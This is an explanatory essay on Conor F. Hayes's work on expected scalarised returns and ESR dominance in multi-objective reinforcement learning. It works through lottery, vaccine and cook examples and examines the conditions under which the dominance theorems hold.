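# Conor F. Hayes on expected scalarised returns and ESR dominance

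## When should an agent maximise the utility of one outcome instead of the average outcome?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error. The agent takes an action, receives a reward, usually a single number, and gradually learns behaviour that earns a high total. Many practical problems have more than one goal. A commuter, for example, may want a trip that is both short and cheap. In multi-objective reinforcement learning, the reward is therefore a vector, a list with one number for each objective. The right trade-off between objectives depends on the preferences of a person, whom researchers call the user.

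Conor F. Hayes's doctoral thesis at the University of Galway, *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning & Planning for the Expected Scalarised Returns* (2022), examines what an agent should aim for when chance affects its results. The agent could choose the behaviour whose average result the user values most. Or it could work out how much the user would value each possible result and maximise the average of those values. Hayes set out to show that the two aims can call for different behaviour even when an agent acts alone, that average results are not enough to compare options under the second aim, and that algorithms can still find good options if they track the whole spread of results. Hayes has since joined Cognizant AI Lab and co-authored *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, with Qiu, Gan and colleagues, on fine-tuning language models without reinforcement learning.

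### Two places to put the average

A policy is an agent's rule for choosing an action in each situation. One complete run of a policy produces a series of reward vectors, and their sum is the return, R. Most definitions also shrink later rewards by a discount factor, but this doesn't affect anything below. The same policy can produce different returns on different runs because actions have uncertain effects.

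A utility function, u, turns a return vector into one number that measures how much the user values it. Hayes assumes only that u is increasing, meaning that it rises when one objective improves and none gets worse. The simplest kind is linear, which multiplies each objective by a fixed weight and adds the results. A user who needs some minimum level of every objective has a nonlinear utility function, because no surplus in one objective makes up for a shortfall in another.

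Writing E for the probability-weighted average, the two criteria are:

- scalarised expected returns (SER): u(E[R])
- expected scalarised returns (ESR): E[u(R)]

Scalarised expected returns (SER) applies the utility function to the average of the return vectors, while expected scalarised returns (ESR) applies it to every possible return and then averages the results. ESR is the expected utility of economics and decision theory, with a vector as the outcome. Hayes, Verstraeten and colleagues (2021) point out in *Expected Scalarised Returns Dominance* that SER nevertheless became the default in work on single agents with several objectives, while researchers who study games with several objectives mostly use ESR.

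Hayes's thesis credits the distinction to a 2013 survey by Diederik Roijers, later one of Hayes's supervisors, and co-authors, which described ESR and listed it as an open problem. In *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning for the Expected Utility of the Return*, Roijers, Steckelmacher and Nowé (2018) proposed a learning method for ESR and illustrated the need for it with a cook who must gather fish and firewood before a feast. Grilling one fish takes two pieces of wood, so the utility is the number of fish or half the number of pieces of wood (rounded down), whichever is smaller. Suppose the cook tosses a coin to decide whether to spend the whole afternoon fishing, which brings 4 fish, or collecting wood, which brings 8 pieces. The average return is 2 fish and 4 pieces of wood, which has a utility of 2, so SER gives the coin toss a score of 2. ESR gives it 0, because the cook ends every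 actual afternoon with either no wood or no fish and can't grill anything.

Earlier publications had already pointed out that, for a single agent, a policy can look good by SER and worthless by ESR. Hayes acknowledges that Roijers and colleagues touched on the difference but says they did not investigate it formally. The explicit demonstrations, by Rădulescu and co-authors in 2020, concerned several agents. Hayes makes a fairly small addition at this stage, a worked example in which the criterion determines which of two options is preferred. The larger additions concern users whose utility function is not yet known.

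### The two lotteries

The worked example is a choice between two lotteries, each with two objectives. Lottery L1 returns (4, 3) or (2, 3), each with probability 0.5. Lottery L2 returns (1, 3) with probability 0.9 and (10, 2) with probability 0.1. The user's utility function is u = x₁² + x₂², which increases with each objective as long as neither is negative.

Under SER, the agent averages the returns before applying the utility function. L1 has an average return of (3, 3), which gives a utility of 3² + 3² = 18. L2 has an average return of (1.9, 2.9), which gives a utility of 3.61 + 8.41 = 12.02. The agent therefore chooses L1.

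ESR applies u to each prize before averaging. The prizes in L1 have utilities of 25 and 13, which average to 19. The prizes in L2 have utilities of 10 and 104, which average to 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 104 = 19.4, so L2 is slightly better under ESR.

The reversal comes from the squares in the utility function. The average of a random quantity's square equals the square of its average plus its variance, a measure of spread. The variances add up to 1 in L1 and 7.38 in L2, so the ESR scores exceed the SER scores by those amounts. A user with this utility function likes spread, so ESR favours the gamble. With a utility function that flattens out as the objectives rise, spread would lower the ESR score instead.

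In the example, L1 has the higher average on both objectives, so under SER every user with an increasing utility function should choose L1. An algorithm that compared only averages would discard L2 before learning anything about the user, even though this user prefers L2.

None of this can happen with a linear utility function. If u is a weighted sum, then

u(E[R]) = w₁E[R₁] + w₂E[R₂] = E[w₁R₁ + w₂R₂] = E[u(R)],

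because the average of a sum is the sum of the averages. With both weights equal to 1, L1 scores 6 and L2 scores 4.8, whichever way one does the calculation. The choice between SER and ESR matters only for users whose preferences are nonlinear.

### What repetition changes

The usual rule is that SER suits policies that the user runs many times and ESR suits policies that the user runs once. Suppose the user plays the same lottery n times independently and cares only about the average prize vector. Averaging does not change the mean but divides the variance by n, so the expected utility of the average is 18 + 1/n for L1 and 12.02 + 7.38/n for L2.

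| Plays averaged together (n) | L1 | L2 | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (ESR) | 19 | 19.4 | L2 |
| 2 | 18.5 | 15.71 | L1 |
| 10 | 18.1 | 12.76 | L1 |
| Limit as n grows (SER) | 18 | 12.02 | L1 |

L1 is already well ahead with two plays, so SER can be a good guide for a user who pools the results, even when the number of runs is small. The case for ESR in this example depends on there being exactly one play.

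But pooling assumes that the user can carry prizes over from one play to the next. Someone who plays L2 a thousand times and spends each prize the same day, carrying nothing over, gets an average utility of 19.4 per play. They would get 19 from L1, and no number of repetitions would close the gap. The choice therefore depends on whether a good run can make up for a bad one, not on the number of runs.

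Hayes illustrates the choice with a power plant that runs the same policy every day. If the regulator limits emissions over a whole year, Hayes recommends SER, since clean days offset dirty ones. If the regulator fines the plant for each day on which it exceeds a limit, Hayes recommends ESR. Suppose the daily limit is 100 tonnes, and one policy emits 90 tonnes every day while another emits 60 or 120 tonnes with equal probability. Both average 90 tonnes a day, and both will in practice keep within a yearly cap of 36,500 tonnes. Under daily fines, the steady policy incurs no fines and the variable one incurs a fine on about 182 days a year. ESR fits the daily fines because the fine, and so the utility, depends on the outcome of each run. The example fits poorly with the phrase "single execution" in Hayes's definition of the criterion, since the plant runs its policy 365 times a year in both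 cases.

The yearly cap is a less clean example of SER than it looks, because a year's emissions are also an outcome that happens once. Suppose a plant's daily emissions vary around an average of exactly 100 tonnes. The plant complies on average, but its total will exceed the cap in roughly half of all years. As the number of runs grows, the many-run calculation approaches SER only if the utility function has no jump at the average, and a legal cap creates a jump there. It would be safer to treat the whole year as one run and apply ESR to it, using SER as a convenient approximation for plants whose emissions stay far from the cap.

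Roijers and colleagues made part of this point in 2018. They call SER correct when the *same user* can run the policy many times and the average determines that user's utility, but they add that ESR can be the right choice even for a repeated policy. In their example, a commute that is quick and pleasant on some days and long and miserable on others can have an acceptable average and still leave the commuter worse off than a commute that is always average. The "same user" condition also matters in medicine. A hospital may apply one treatment policy to thousands of patients, but other patients' recoveries do not compensate the patient who had severe side effects.

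*Optimising Utility Functions in Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes* (Rodriguez-Soto, 2026), the most recent statement of the rule, assigns ESR to cases where utility depends on the outcome of "each particular execution". This wording is better than that of earlier versions and clearly covers the daily fines. For a fuller discussion, the paper cites *A practical guide to multi-objective reinforcement learning and planning* (2021), by Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues. Its example of SER is worse than earlier ones. It describes a commuter who wants to minimise average travel time over months or years, whereas Roijers and colleagues used commuting to illustrate ESR. Both uses can be right, since one commuter may have a boss who counts late arrivals while another minds only the hours lost. But a traveller who cares only about average time has a linear utility function, so the two criteria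 rank the routes identically.

### How much depends on the choice

Hayes argues that ESR deserves serious attention because many important decisions are made only once. In a medical setting, a patient may have one chance to choose a treatment. The thesis bases an experiment on this situation, with a choice among vaccines that differ in safety and effectiveness. The 2021 paper adds the example of a town that gets most of its electricity from solar farms and can cover the gaps with either a natural gas plant or lithium-ion batteries. The town wants low emissions and a supply that never falls short. Because it will build only one facility, Hayes and colleagues argue that it should consider the full distribution of possible outcomes for both objectives, since an average leaves out too much. Hayes, Reymond and colleagues (2021) make the same point in *Distributional Monte Carlo Tree Search for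 Risk-Aware and Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, where they argue that the expected return gives the decision maker too little information about the good or harm that a decision may do.

Hayes and colleagues warn that using SER where ESR belongs could lead to a suboptimal policy with "catastrophic outcomes". The logic is sound, but the loss in their worked example is small. A user who wrongly picks L1 loses 0.4 units of utility out of 19.4, about 2 per cent. The cook with no grilled fish better illustrates how badly an average can mislead, because there the policy fails on every run. The loss for a real patient or town would depend on the shape of the utility function and the spread of outcomes, and the medical and energy cases include no measurements of either. These cases make it plausible that the criterion matters, but they don't show how often it changes the decision.

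The field has also paid ESR little attention for a practical reason. With a nonlinear utility function, what the agent should do next can depend on what it has already collected. For example, a cook who needs both fish and wood should perhaps keep fishing until he has two fish, then go for wood. When the best action depends on past rewards in this way, the Bellman equation, the recursion behind most reinforcement learning algorithms, no longer holds.

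### Who sets the weights

Hayes also objects more broadly to how engineers handle several objectives. Most either optimise one objective and ignore the rest, or combine them all in a weighted sum. In the thesis, Hayes illustrates the weighted sum with Deep Sea Treasure, a standard test problem in which the agent steers a submarine, collects treasure and burns a unit of fuel at every step. The engineer picks weights for treasure and fuel, trains the agent, observes its behaviour, and tries other weights until the behaviour seems acceptable. Hayes calls this "semi-blind". A small change in the weights can change the behaviour greatly, and the engineer may end up with behaviour that is only close to what anyone wanted.

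Some policies are never optimal under a weighted sum of the objectives, whatever weights the engineer tries. Suppose three policies return (10, 0), (4, 4) and (0, 10). With weights that add up to 1, the middle policy always scores 4, and one of the others always scores at least 5. The weighted sum therefore never selects the middle policy, even for a user who needs some of each objective and would prefer it.

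Hayes's second objection is moral. The person who tunes the weights is usually an AI engineer with no special knowledge of the problem, yet the weights determine how much safety to give up for speed, or how much pollution to accept for power. Following earlier work by Peter Vamplew and co-authors, Hayes warns that the resulting policy may have unintended and potentially serious side effects that a domain expert could have avoided. Hayes proposes that developers either ask a domain expert for a utility function and compute the best policy for it, or compute a set of good policies and let the expert choose.

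The argument for keeping the objectives separate holds under SER as well as ESR, but it also matters for choosing between them. The two criteria coincide under a weighted sum, so an engineer who starts from weights never has to ask whether the user will live with one outcome or with the average of many. That engineer has assumed, without checking with the user, that the user's preferences are linear.

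Handing the choice to a domain expert does not fully solve the problem Hayes raises. A doctor knows far more about side effects than a programmer does, but the patient has to live with them, and two patients with the same illness may want different treatments. Hayes's later work comes closer to addressing this difficulty. The thesis lists trustworthy AI as a direction for future research. Hayes's supervisor, Patrick Mannion, had already written about the topic with Heintz and colleagues in *Multi-Objective Decision Making for Trustworthy AI* (2021), which includes safety, ethics, fairness and explainability among the requirements for a trustworthy system. Hayes then co-wrote *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2024) with Vamplew and colleagues, an overview of how vector rewards could help to build AI that serves people with differing values.

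## How does ESR dominance compare policies when the user's preferences are unknown?

The calculations so far used a known utility function, but an agent often has to learn before anyone can write one down. For example, a patient may not know how much protection they would give up for milder side effects until they see the options. Researchers call this the unknown utility function scenario and divide it into three phases. In the learning phase, an algorithm computes a set of policies, assuming only that the user's utility function is increasing. In the selection phase, the user's preferences become known and they pick the policy that suits them best. In the execution phase, the agent runs that policy.

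The set should contain a best policy for every possible user and be small enough for a person to look through. As Hayes notes in the thesis, users whose preferences change can also pick another policy from it without new learning. Selection is the least developed phase. In the thesis, Hayes describes how to present a large set to a user as an open question, and the experiments in the 2021 paper on ESR dominance cover only the learning phase.

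### Five vaccines

In that paper, Hayes and colleagues describe a patient who must be vaccinated to enter another country. A doctor has one chance to choose among five vaccines, each with an uncertain result. Each result is rated separately for safety and effectiveness, from 0 to 5, with 5 the best.

| Vaccine | Possible results (safety, effectiveness) and their probabilities | Average |
|---|---|---|
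| 1 | (2, 0) 0.05; (2, 1) 0.05; (3, 2) 0.1; (4, 2) 0.8 | (3.7, 1.85) |
| 2 | (0, 0) 0.1; (1, 1) 0.1; (2, 0) 0.5; (2, 1) 0.3 | (1.7, 0.4) |
| 3 | (1, 0) 0.1; (1, 3) 0.1; (3, 4) 0.2; (5, 4) 0.6 | (3.8, 3.5) |
| 4 | (1, 0) 0.1; (2, 1) 0.4; (3, 1) 0.4; (3, 2) 0.1 | (2.4, 1.0) |
| 5 | (0, 0) 0.8; (1, 1) 0.05; (1, 2) 0.05; (4, 0) 0.1 | (0.5, 0.15) |

The usual way to narrow down such a list is Pareto dominance. One policy Pareto dominates another if its average is at least as high on every objective and higher on at least one. The undominated policies form the Pareto front. Under SER, the Pareto front contains an optimal policy for every increasing utility function. Vaccine 3 has the highest average on both objectives, so it is the only policy on the Pareto front.

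Now suppose the patient is particularly worried about severe side effects, which correspond to a safety rating below 2. Let the patient's utility be the sum of the safety and effectiveness ratings, plus a bonus of 20 if the safety rating is at least 2. Vaccine 1 always gets the bonus, so its expected utility is 3.7 + 1.85 + 20 = 25.55. Vaccine 3 does not get it one time in five, so its expected utility is 3.8 + 3.5 + 0.8 × 20 = 23.3. Under ESR, the patient should choose vaccine 1. SER favours vaccine 3 because it applies the utility function to the average ratings. Vaccine 3's average safety rating is 3.8, so it gets the full bonus and scores 27.3, against 25.55 for vaccine 1.

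The bonus could be smaller, but Vaccine 1 comes out ahead only if it exceeds 8.75, which is a lot when the two ratings together can't exceed 10. But for a traveller who mainly wants the entry stamp and gives effectiveness almost no weight, a bonus of just over half a point is enough, since the two vaccines have nearly the same average safety.

### What the agent has to store

An agent that keeps only average vectors can't serve this patient, because E[R] doesn't determine E[u(R)]. For example, the cook who tosses a coin never grills a fish, while a cook who brings home 2 fish and 4 pieces of wood every day always grills two. Both have the same average, so any rule that uses only averages treats them alike.

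Under ESR, the agent must keep the whole distribution of returns because comparing averages can discard the option a user prefers, as happened to lottery L2 and vaccine 1. Hayes and colleagues conclude that the agent must keep the distribution from the fact that nobody can compute an expected utility until u is known. This argument is incomplete, since nobody can compute u(E[R]) without u either, yet Pareto dominance works well for SER.

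The thesis illustrates the argument with a pair of lotteries that does not suit it well, because comparing their averages gives the right answer for every user. The first lottery returns (8, 2) with probability 0.6 and (6, 1) with probability 0.4. The second returns (5, 1) with probability 0.9 and (8, 0) with probability 0.1. The first has the higher average in both objectives, (7.2, 1.6) against (5.3, 0.9). Every user with an increasing utility function should also prefer it, since both of its returns are better than (5, 1) and its (8, 2) is also better than (8, 0).

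*Distributional Multi-Objective Decision Making* (Röpke, Hayes and colleagues, 2023) gives a clearer example. A patient wants a treatment that balances efficacy and comfort, and the patient's utility is the product of the two. Treatment A gives (1, 0) or (0, 1) with equal probability, and treatment B always gives (0.45, 0.45). A has the higher average on both objectives, but its expected utility is 0, while B's is 0.2025.

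The agent therefore has to store each policy's return distribution, which lists every return vector the policy can produce and its probability. Once the user's utility function is known, the user or a program can apply it to these distributions to compute each policy's ESR score. The distributions are also useful to someone who never writes down a utility function. Hayes suggests that users could look through them and reject any policy with an unacceptable chance of a bad outcome, which an average would hide.

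*It's a matter of timescale* (2026) adds a third criterion, which applies the utility function to each individual reward and adds up the results. It agrees with SER and ESR when the utility function is linear, so averages are enough in that case, but all three can disagree for other functions. Pareto dominance is still a standard way to define a set of solutions, and *Objective-Behavior Alignment* (2026) applies it to average vectors for this purpose.

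### Comparing distributions on one objective

If the agent stores distributions, it needs a way to tell when one is better than another for every user. Hayes and colleagues use first-order stochastic dominance (FSD), a criterion from economics and decision theory.

Suppose there is only one objective, and let X and Y be the returns of two policies. The cumulative distribution function (CDF) of X, written F_X(z), is the probability that X comes out at or below z. X first-order stochastically dominates Y if

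F_X(z) ≤ F_Y(z) for every z.

A low CDF is good because it means a small chance of ending up at or below a given level. X is therefore at least as likely as Y to exceed any level.

On safety alone, vaccine 1 dominates vaccine 4. The chance of a rating of 1 or less is 0 for vaccine 1 and 0.1 for vaccine 4. The chances are 0.1 and 0.5 for a rating of 2 or less, 0.2 and 1 for 3 or less, and 1 for both vaccines for 4 or less. Vaccine 3 has a slightly higher average safety rating than vaccine 1 but does not dominate it, because vaccine 3 has a 0.2 chance of a rating of 1 or less and vaccine 1 has none.

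FSD guarantees at least as high an expected utility for every increasing u. To see why, suppose that all returns lie between a and b and that u has a derivative, u′. Integration by parts gives

E[u(X)] = ∫ u(z) dF_X(z) = u(b) − ∫ₐᵇ u′(z) F_X(z) dz.

The first term is the utility of the best possible return. The integral subtracts what the user loses, on average, because X falls short of it. The same formula holds for Y, and subtracting one from the other cancels u(b):

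E[u(X)] − E[u(Y)] = ∫ₐᵇ u′(z) [F_Y(z) − F_X(z)] dz.

Since u is increasing, u′ is never negative. Since X dominates Y, the bracket is never negative either. The integral is therefore at least zero, so E[u(X)] ≥ E[u(Y)].

The 2021 paper's proof, which builds on a standard microeconomics textbook, instead integrates over the whole number line. This requires some care if u grows without limit. Integrating over a finite range avoids that difficulty and covers any task with bounded returns.

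The safety ratings of vaccines 1 and 4 illustrate the formula. The gap between their CDFs is 0.1 for levels between 1 and 2, 0.4 between 2 and 3, and 0.8 between 3 and 4. If a user's utility equals the rating, u′ is 1 everywhere and the gaps add up to 1.3, which is the difference between the average ratings of 3.7 and 2.4. A user who cares mostly about avoiding the lowest ratings gives more weight to the first gap, and one who wants the highest ratings gives more to the last. But no increasing utility function gives any gap a negative weight, so no user with such a function prefers vaccine 4 on safety.

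With one objective, FSD holds exactly when no user with an increasing utility function would prefer the other policy. If F_X is higher than F_Y at some level z, Y is more likely than X to exceed z, so a user who cares almost exclusively about exceeding z will prefer Y.

### From one objective to two

With two objectives, ESR dominance uses the joint CDF. For a vector v = (v₁, v₂), F_X(v) is the probability that the first objective is at most v₁ and the second is at most v₂, computed by summing the probabilities of all return vectors that meet both conditions. If v₂ is set to the highest possible value, the second condition always holds and F_X(v) is the CDF of the first objective alone. Comparing joint CDFs therefore also compares the policies on each objective separately.

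Hayes and colleagues define ESR dominance by adding a strict difference to FSD. X ESR-dominates Y if

- F_X(v) ≤ F_Y(v) for every v, and
- F_X(v) < F_Y(v) for at least one v.

The ESR set contains every policy that no other policy ESR-dominates. Hayes and colleagues also give versions of this definition that refer to utilities, but this one needs no information about the user, so an algorithm can apply it during the learning phase. With two objectives rather than one, the guarantee requires a further condition on how the user's utility function combines them.

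A policy that ESR-dominates another has an average at least as high on every objective, because the CDF comparison holds for each objective separately. The reverse is false, as vaccine 3 shows. ESR dominance is also transitive, so if one policy dominates a second and the second dominates a third, the first dominates the third. An algorithm can therefore drop a policy as soon as another dominates it, even if that other policy is dropped later.

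When returns have a finite number of possible values, checking the condition for "every v" takes only a finite number of comparisons, because the joint CDF is a step function that changes only at those values. With two ratings from 0 to 5, there are at most 36 combinations to check.

### Which vaccines survive

Vaccine 1 ESR-dominates vaccine 4. Each cell below gives the joint CDF of vaccine 1, followed by that of vaccine 4.

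| | Effectiveness 0 | Effectiveness 1 or less | Effectiveness 2 or less |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety 1 or less | 0 / 0.1 | 0 / 0.1 | 0 / 0.1 |
| Safety 2 or less | 0.05 / 0.1 | 0.1 / 0.5 | 0.1 / 0.5 |
| Safety 3 or less | 0.05 / 0.1 | 0.1 / 0.9 | 0.2 / 1 |
| Safety 4 or less | 0.05 / 0.1 | 0.1 / 0.9 | 1 / 1 |

The first number is never higher than the second and is usually lower, so ESR dominance rules out vaccine 4. Pairing the two vaccines' results also shows why nobody should want vaccine 4. Its 0.1 chance of (1, 0) pairs with vaccine 1's 0.1 chance of (2, 0) or (2, 1), its chance of (3, 2) pairs with vaccine 1's chance of the same result, and its remaining results, (2, 1) and (3, 1), pair with vaccine 1's (4, 2). Vaccine 1 is at least as good on both objectives in every pair, and better in most. Its expected utility is therefore higher for every user with an increasing utility function,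 regardless of any further conditions the general guarantee requires.

Vaccine 3 cannot eliminate vaccine 4, because vaccine 3 has a 0.2 chance of a safety rating of 1 or less and vaccine 4 has only a 0.1 chance. So the only vaccine that eliminates vaccine 4 is the one excluded from the Pareto front.

Neither vaccine 1 nor vaccine 3 dominates the other, because their CDFs cross. For a safety rating of 1 or less with any effectiveness, the CDF is 0 for vaccine 1 and 0.2 for vaccine 3. For safety of 4 or less and effectiveness of 2 or less, it is 1 for vaccine 1 and 0.1 for vaccine 3. Vaccines 1 and 3 each dominate vaccines 2 and 5, so they make up the ESR set. Hayes and colleagues' learning algorithm found the same set from samples.

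Vaccines 1 and 3 both belong in the set because each is the best choice for some user. The patient with the safety bonus picks vaccine 1, while someone who adds up the two ratings picks vaccine 3, by 7.3 to 5.55. The set contains each user's best option, but a user who picks the wrong member may do worse than with a discarded vaccine. For example, if the safety bonus were 50, vaccine 1 would score 55.55, the discarded vaccine 4 would score 48.4, and vaccine 3 would score 47.3.

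The 2021 paper includes a second problem with the same pattern. Of five abstract options, the first returns (0, 1) with probability 0.4 and (5, 4) with probability 0.6, and the fifth returns (2, 0) with probability 0.7 and (4, 5) with probability 0.3. The first option has the higher average on both objectives, and it is the only one on the Pareto front. The ESR set keeps both because the fifth always returns at least 2 on the first objective, while the first can return 0. Hayes and colleagues made up the numbers in both problems, so the results show that the Pareto front can lose a policy that some user needs, but not how often this happens in practice.

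### Errors in two definitions

The definition of ESR dominance gives the right answers for the vaccines, but two of the formal statements around it need correcting. Definition 5 in the 2021 paper introduces the "undominated set", which is supposed to contain every policy that is best for some user. With Π for the set of all policies and Z^π for the return distribution of policy π, it reads:

U(Π) = {π ∈ Π | ∃u, ∀π′ ∈ Π : Z^π ⪰_FSD Z^π′}.

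In words, a policy belongs to the set if there is some utility function u for which its distribution first-order dominates that of every policy. But u does not appear after the colon, so the choice of u makes no difference, and the definition simply requires one policy to dominate all the others. None of the five vaccines does, so by this definition the undominated set is empty, even though each user has a best vaccine. Definition 6 has the same problem. It asks for a smaller "coverage set" that contains, for every u, a policy that dominates all others, and no such set exists for the vaccines.

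Replacing the dominance condition with E[u(Z^π)] ≥ E[u(Z^π′)] corrects the definition, because π is then best for the user with utility function u. In the thesis, Hayes defines the SER version correctly, with u applied to the average vectors, but repeats the faulty ESR version as Definition 19. The mistake doesn't affect the vaccine results, because the ESR set uses a different condition, under which a policy belongs to the set if no other policy dominates it.

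A smaller problem is that the ESR set, in Definition 12, can contain policies with identical return distributions. Hayes and colleagues added the strict difference so that each policy in the set would have a unique return distribution, and they call the result a coverage set "given no excess policies exist" in it. But if two policies have identical distributions, neither has a lower CDF anywhere, so neither dominates the other, and both stay unless a third policy dominates them. Dropping the strict condition would be worse, since each would then eliminate the other and the user would lose both. Keeping one policy from each group of identical ones would solve the problem. The thesis changes "given" to "when", which makes the claim depend on a condition that may or may not hold.

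Removing duplicates still doesn't guarantee the smallest possible set, because ESR dominance compares policies only in pairs. Suppose there is only one objective. Policy A returns 0 or 3 with equal probability, policy B always returns 2, and policy C returns 0, 1 or 3 with probabilities 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25. C stays in the set because A is more likely than C to return 0 and B can never return 3, so neither dominates C. But a coin toss between A and B returns 0, 2 or 3 with the same probabilities, which is better than C for every user. The coin toss's expected utility is the average of A's and B's, so every user must also be better off with A or B than with C, though which one depends on the user. Röpke and colleagues acknowledge the same limitation in their own successor to the ESR set, and they propose a second, smaller set that also compares each policy with mixtures of the others.

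## For which users does ESR dominance hold, and what does it say about risk?

With one objective, first-order dominance is a safe guide for every user with an increasing utility function, but ESR dominance with two objectives is not. Theorem 3 in the 2021 paper, which extends the guarantee to return vectors, adds a condition on how the user values the two objectives together. The definitions after it omit this condition. Hayes and colleagues write that they "make no assumptions about the shape of the utility function" except that it is increasing, and in Theorem 4 they claim a higher expected utility for all users with such functions.

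### The condition in Theorem 3

The condition is that the cross-derivative of u is never positive:

∂²u / ∂x₁∂x₂ ≤ 0.

The condition means that a gain in one objective is worth no more when the other objective is high than when it is low. A town that can heat its homes with gas or electricity might meet this condition, since extra gas matters less when electricity is plentiful. The cook who needs both fish and wood does not meet it, since an extra fish is worth more when there is wood to grill it.

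Hayes and colleagues take the condition from a 1975 paper by Scott Richard, who called it multivariate risk aversion. According to Röpke and colleagues, someone with this attitude who chooses between two lotteries avoids the one that contains the worst possible outcome. Suppose that policy A returns (1, 0) or (0, 1) and policy B returns (0, 0) or (1, 1), each with probability 0.5. Each objective is equally likely to be 0 or 1 under either policy, so the policies differ only in whether the good results occur together. A user who meets Richard's condition never prefers B, which can return 0 on both objectives.

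The proof of Theorem 3, which Hayes and colleagues adapt from the economists Anthony Atkinson and François Bourguignon (1982), extends the integration by parts that works for one objective. Suppose that returns lie between (0, 0) and (a, b). Let G(t, z) = F_Y(t, z) − F_X(t, z) be the gap between the joint CDFs of two policies, and let G₁ and G₂ be the same gap for each objective alone. Write u₁ and u₂ for the derivatives of u with respect to each objective, and u₁₂ for the cross-derivative. Then

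E[u(X)] − E[u(Y)] = ∫ u₁(t, b) G₁(t) dt + ∫ u₂(a, z) G₂(z) dz − ∫∫ u₁₂(t, z) G(t, z) dt dz.

If X dominates Y, none of the gaps is negative. The first two integrals compare the policies on each objective separately, and they can't be negative because u is increasing. The double integral is subtracted, so u₁₂ must be zero or negative to keep it from counting against X. The proof needs the condition on u₁₂ only here. If u₁₂ is positive, the subtracted term can outweigh the other two.

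The condition also changes with the number of objectives. Röpke and colleagues note that in 1988 Marco Scarsini proved a version for any number of objectives. With three, the same expansion gains a term containing the triple cross-derivative, which has to be at least zero, so checking the objectives in pairs isn't enough.

### A user who loses the better policy

A dominates B by the CDF test. The joint CDF at (0, 0) is 0 for A and 0.5 for B, because only B can return (0, 0). At (1, 0) and (0, 1) it is 0.5 for both, and at (1, 1) it is 1 for both. B is therefore not in the ESR set.

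Suppose a user's utility function is u = x₁x₂ + 0.1(x₁ + x₂), which rises with each objective. Both of A's returns have a utility of 0.1, so A's expected utility is 0.1. B's returns have utilities of 0 and 1.2, so its expected utility is 0.6. This user should choose B, which has six times the expected utility of A, but is never shown it. In the formula above, G₁ and G₂ are zero, G is 0.5 over the whole unit square and u₁₂ is 1, so A's expected utility minus B's is −0.5.

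The cook runs into the same trouble. His coin toss brings (4, 0) or (0, 8), and he never eats. Suppose that another policy brings either nothing or 4 fish and 8 pieces of wood, with equal probability. It feeds him four fish on half of all days. The coin toss ESR-dominates it. (The cook's utility function is flat in places, but a tiny bonus for every extra fish or piece of wood makes it strictly increasing without changing the ranking.)

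This is awkward for Hayes's case for ESR, because the paper's standard example of a nonlinear preference is a user who needs a minimum level of every objective. If that user gains nothing from meeting only some of the minimums, the objectives are complements, as they are for the cook, and Theorem 3 doesn't apply. The theorem does cover the patient with the safety bonus, because the bonus depends only on safety.

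### Succeeding at one thing or at both

One minus the joint CDF at v is the probability that at least one objective exceeds its level in v. ESR dominance therefore requires X to be at least as likely as Y to succeed on at least one objective, wherever the two levels are set. It doesn't compare their chances of succeeding on both. A always succeeds on exactly one objective, while B succeeds on both half the time and on neither the other half.

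Hayes and colleagues say that ESR dominance can be calculated with either the CDF test in Definition 10 or a second test, Definition 9, which compares the probabilities that each policy's return Pareto dominates v. For v = (0, 0), that probability is 1 for A and 0.5 for B. For v = (1, 0), it is 0 for A and 0.5 for B, since only (1, 1) Pareto dominates (1, 0). Neither policy dominates the other under Definition 9, but A dominates B under Definition 10, so the two tests are not equivalent.

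Statisticians have long distinguished between such orders. *Cone distribution functions and quantiles for multivariate random variables* (2016) notes that first-order dominance has two versions: the lower orthant order, which uses the joint CDF, and the upper orthant order, which uses the joint survival function, the probability that every objective exceeds its level. B dominates A under the survival function, which reverses the CDF result. Definition 9 is close to the upper orthant order but differs when a return ties with v on one objective.

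For users with a positive cross-derivative, the dominance test should compare survival functions, since A and B show that comparing joint CDFs gives the wrong result for them. Hayes and colleagues mention that Atkinson and Bourguignon also dealt with such users, and they leave the extension to future work. An algorithm could eliminate a policy only if another dominates it on both tests, but this would still not cover users whose objectives are complements at some levels and substitutes at others.

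### When an elimination is safe for everyone

*Multivariate Majorization in Principal-Agents Models* (2023) gives a test that works for every increasing utility function. X must be no more likely than Y to land in any lower set, which is a set that contains, along with any vector, every worse vector. Comparing joint CDFs checks only the rectangular lower sets. The returns that fall short of 1 on at least one objective form an L-shaped lower set, and A fails the full test because it always lands there, while B does so only half the time. *The linear stochastic order and directed inference for multivariate ordered distributions* (2013) notes that the orthant orders are weaker than the usual multivariate order. According to *Bayesian Polarization* (2025), the usual order covers all increasing utility functions, but the orthant order based on survival functions covers only products of nonnegative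 increasing functions, one per objective.

A theorem by Volker Strassen (1965) gives a more practical form of the same test. X is at least as good as Y for every increasing u exactly when one can pair their returns, matching equal amounts of probability, so that X's return is at least as good as Y's on every objective in every pair. Light (2026) points out in *Tractable Relaxations of Multivariate Stochastic Dominance via Optimal Transport and CVaR* that, for policies with finitely many returns, an algorithm can look for such a pairing by solving a transportation problem. The pairing fails for A and B because A has no return that is at least as good as B's (1, 1) on both objectives.

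Every elimination in the 2021 paper passes this stricter test. Vaccine 1 can be paired with vaccine 4, as shown earlier, and the other vaccines are easier. Vaccine 1's 0.1 chance of (2, 0) or (2, 1) covers vaccine 2's 0.1 chance of (0, 0), and its remaining results, (3, 2) and (4, 2), beat everything else that vaccine 2 can produce. Its 0.8 chance of (4, 2) also more than covers vaccine 5's 0.2 chance of anything better than (0, 0). In the problem with five abstract options, the pairings are:

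| Eliminated option | Its returns | Option that beats it | How the returns pair up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | (1, 0) 0.85; (3, 2) 0.15 | 5 | (2, 0) covers 0.7 of (1, 0); (4, 5) covers the rest |
| 3 | (2, 0) 0.75; (4, 2) 0.25 | 5 | (2, 0) covers 0.7 of (2, 0); (4, 5) covers the rest |
| 4 | (0, 1) 0.8; (1, 2) 0.2 | 1 | (0, 1) covers 0.4 of (0, 1); (5, 4) covers the rest |

So the gap in the theory does no harm in either problem. But this also means that the experiments could not have exposed it.

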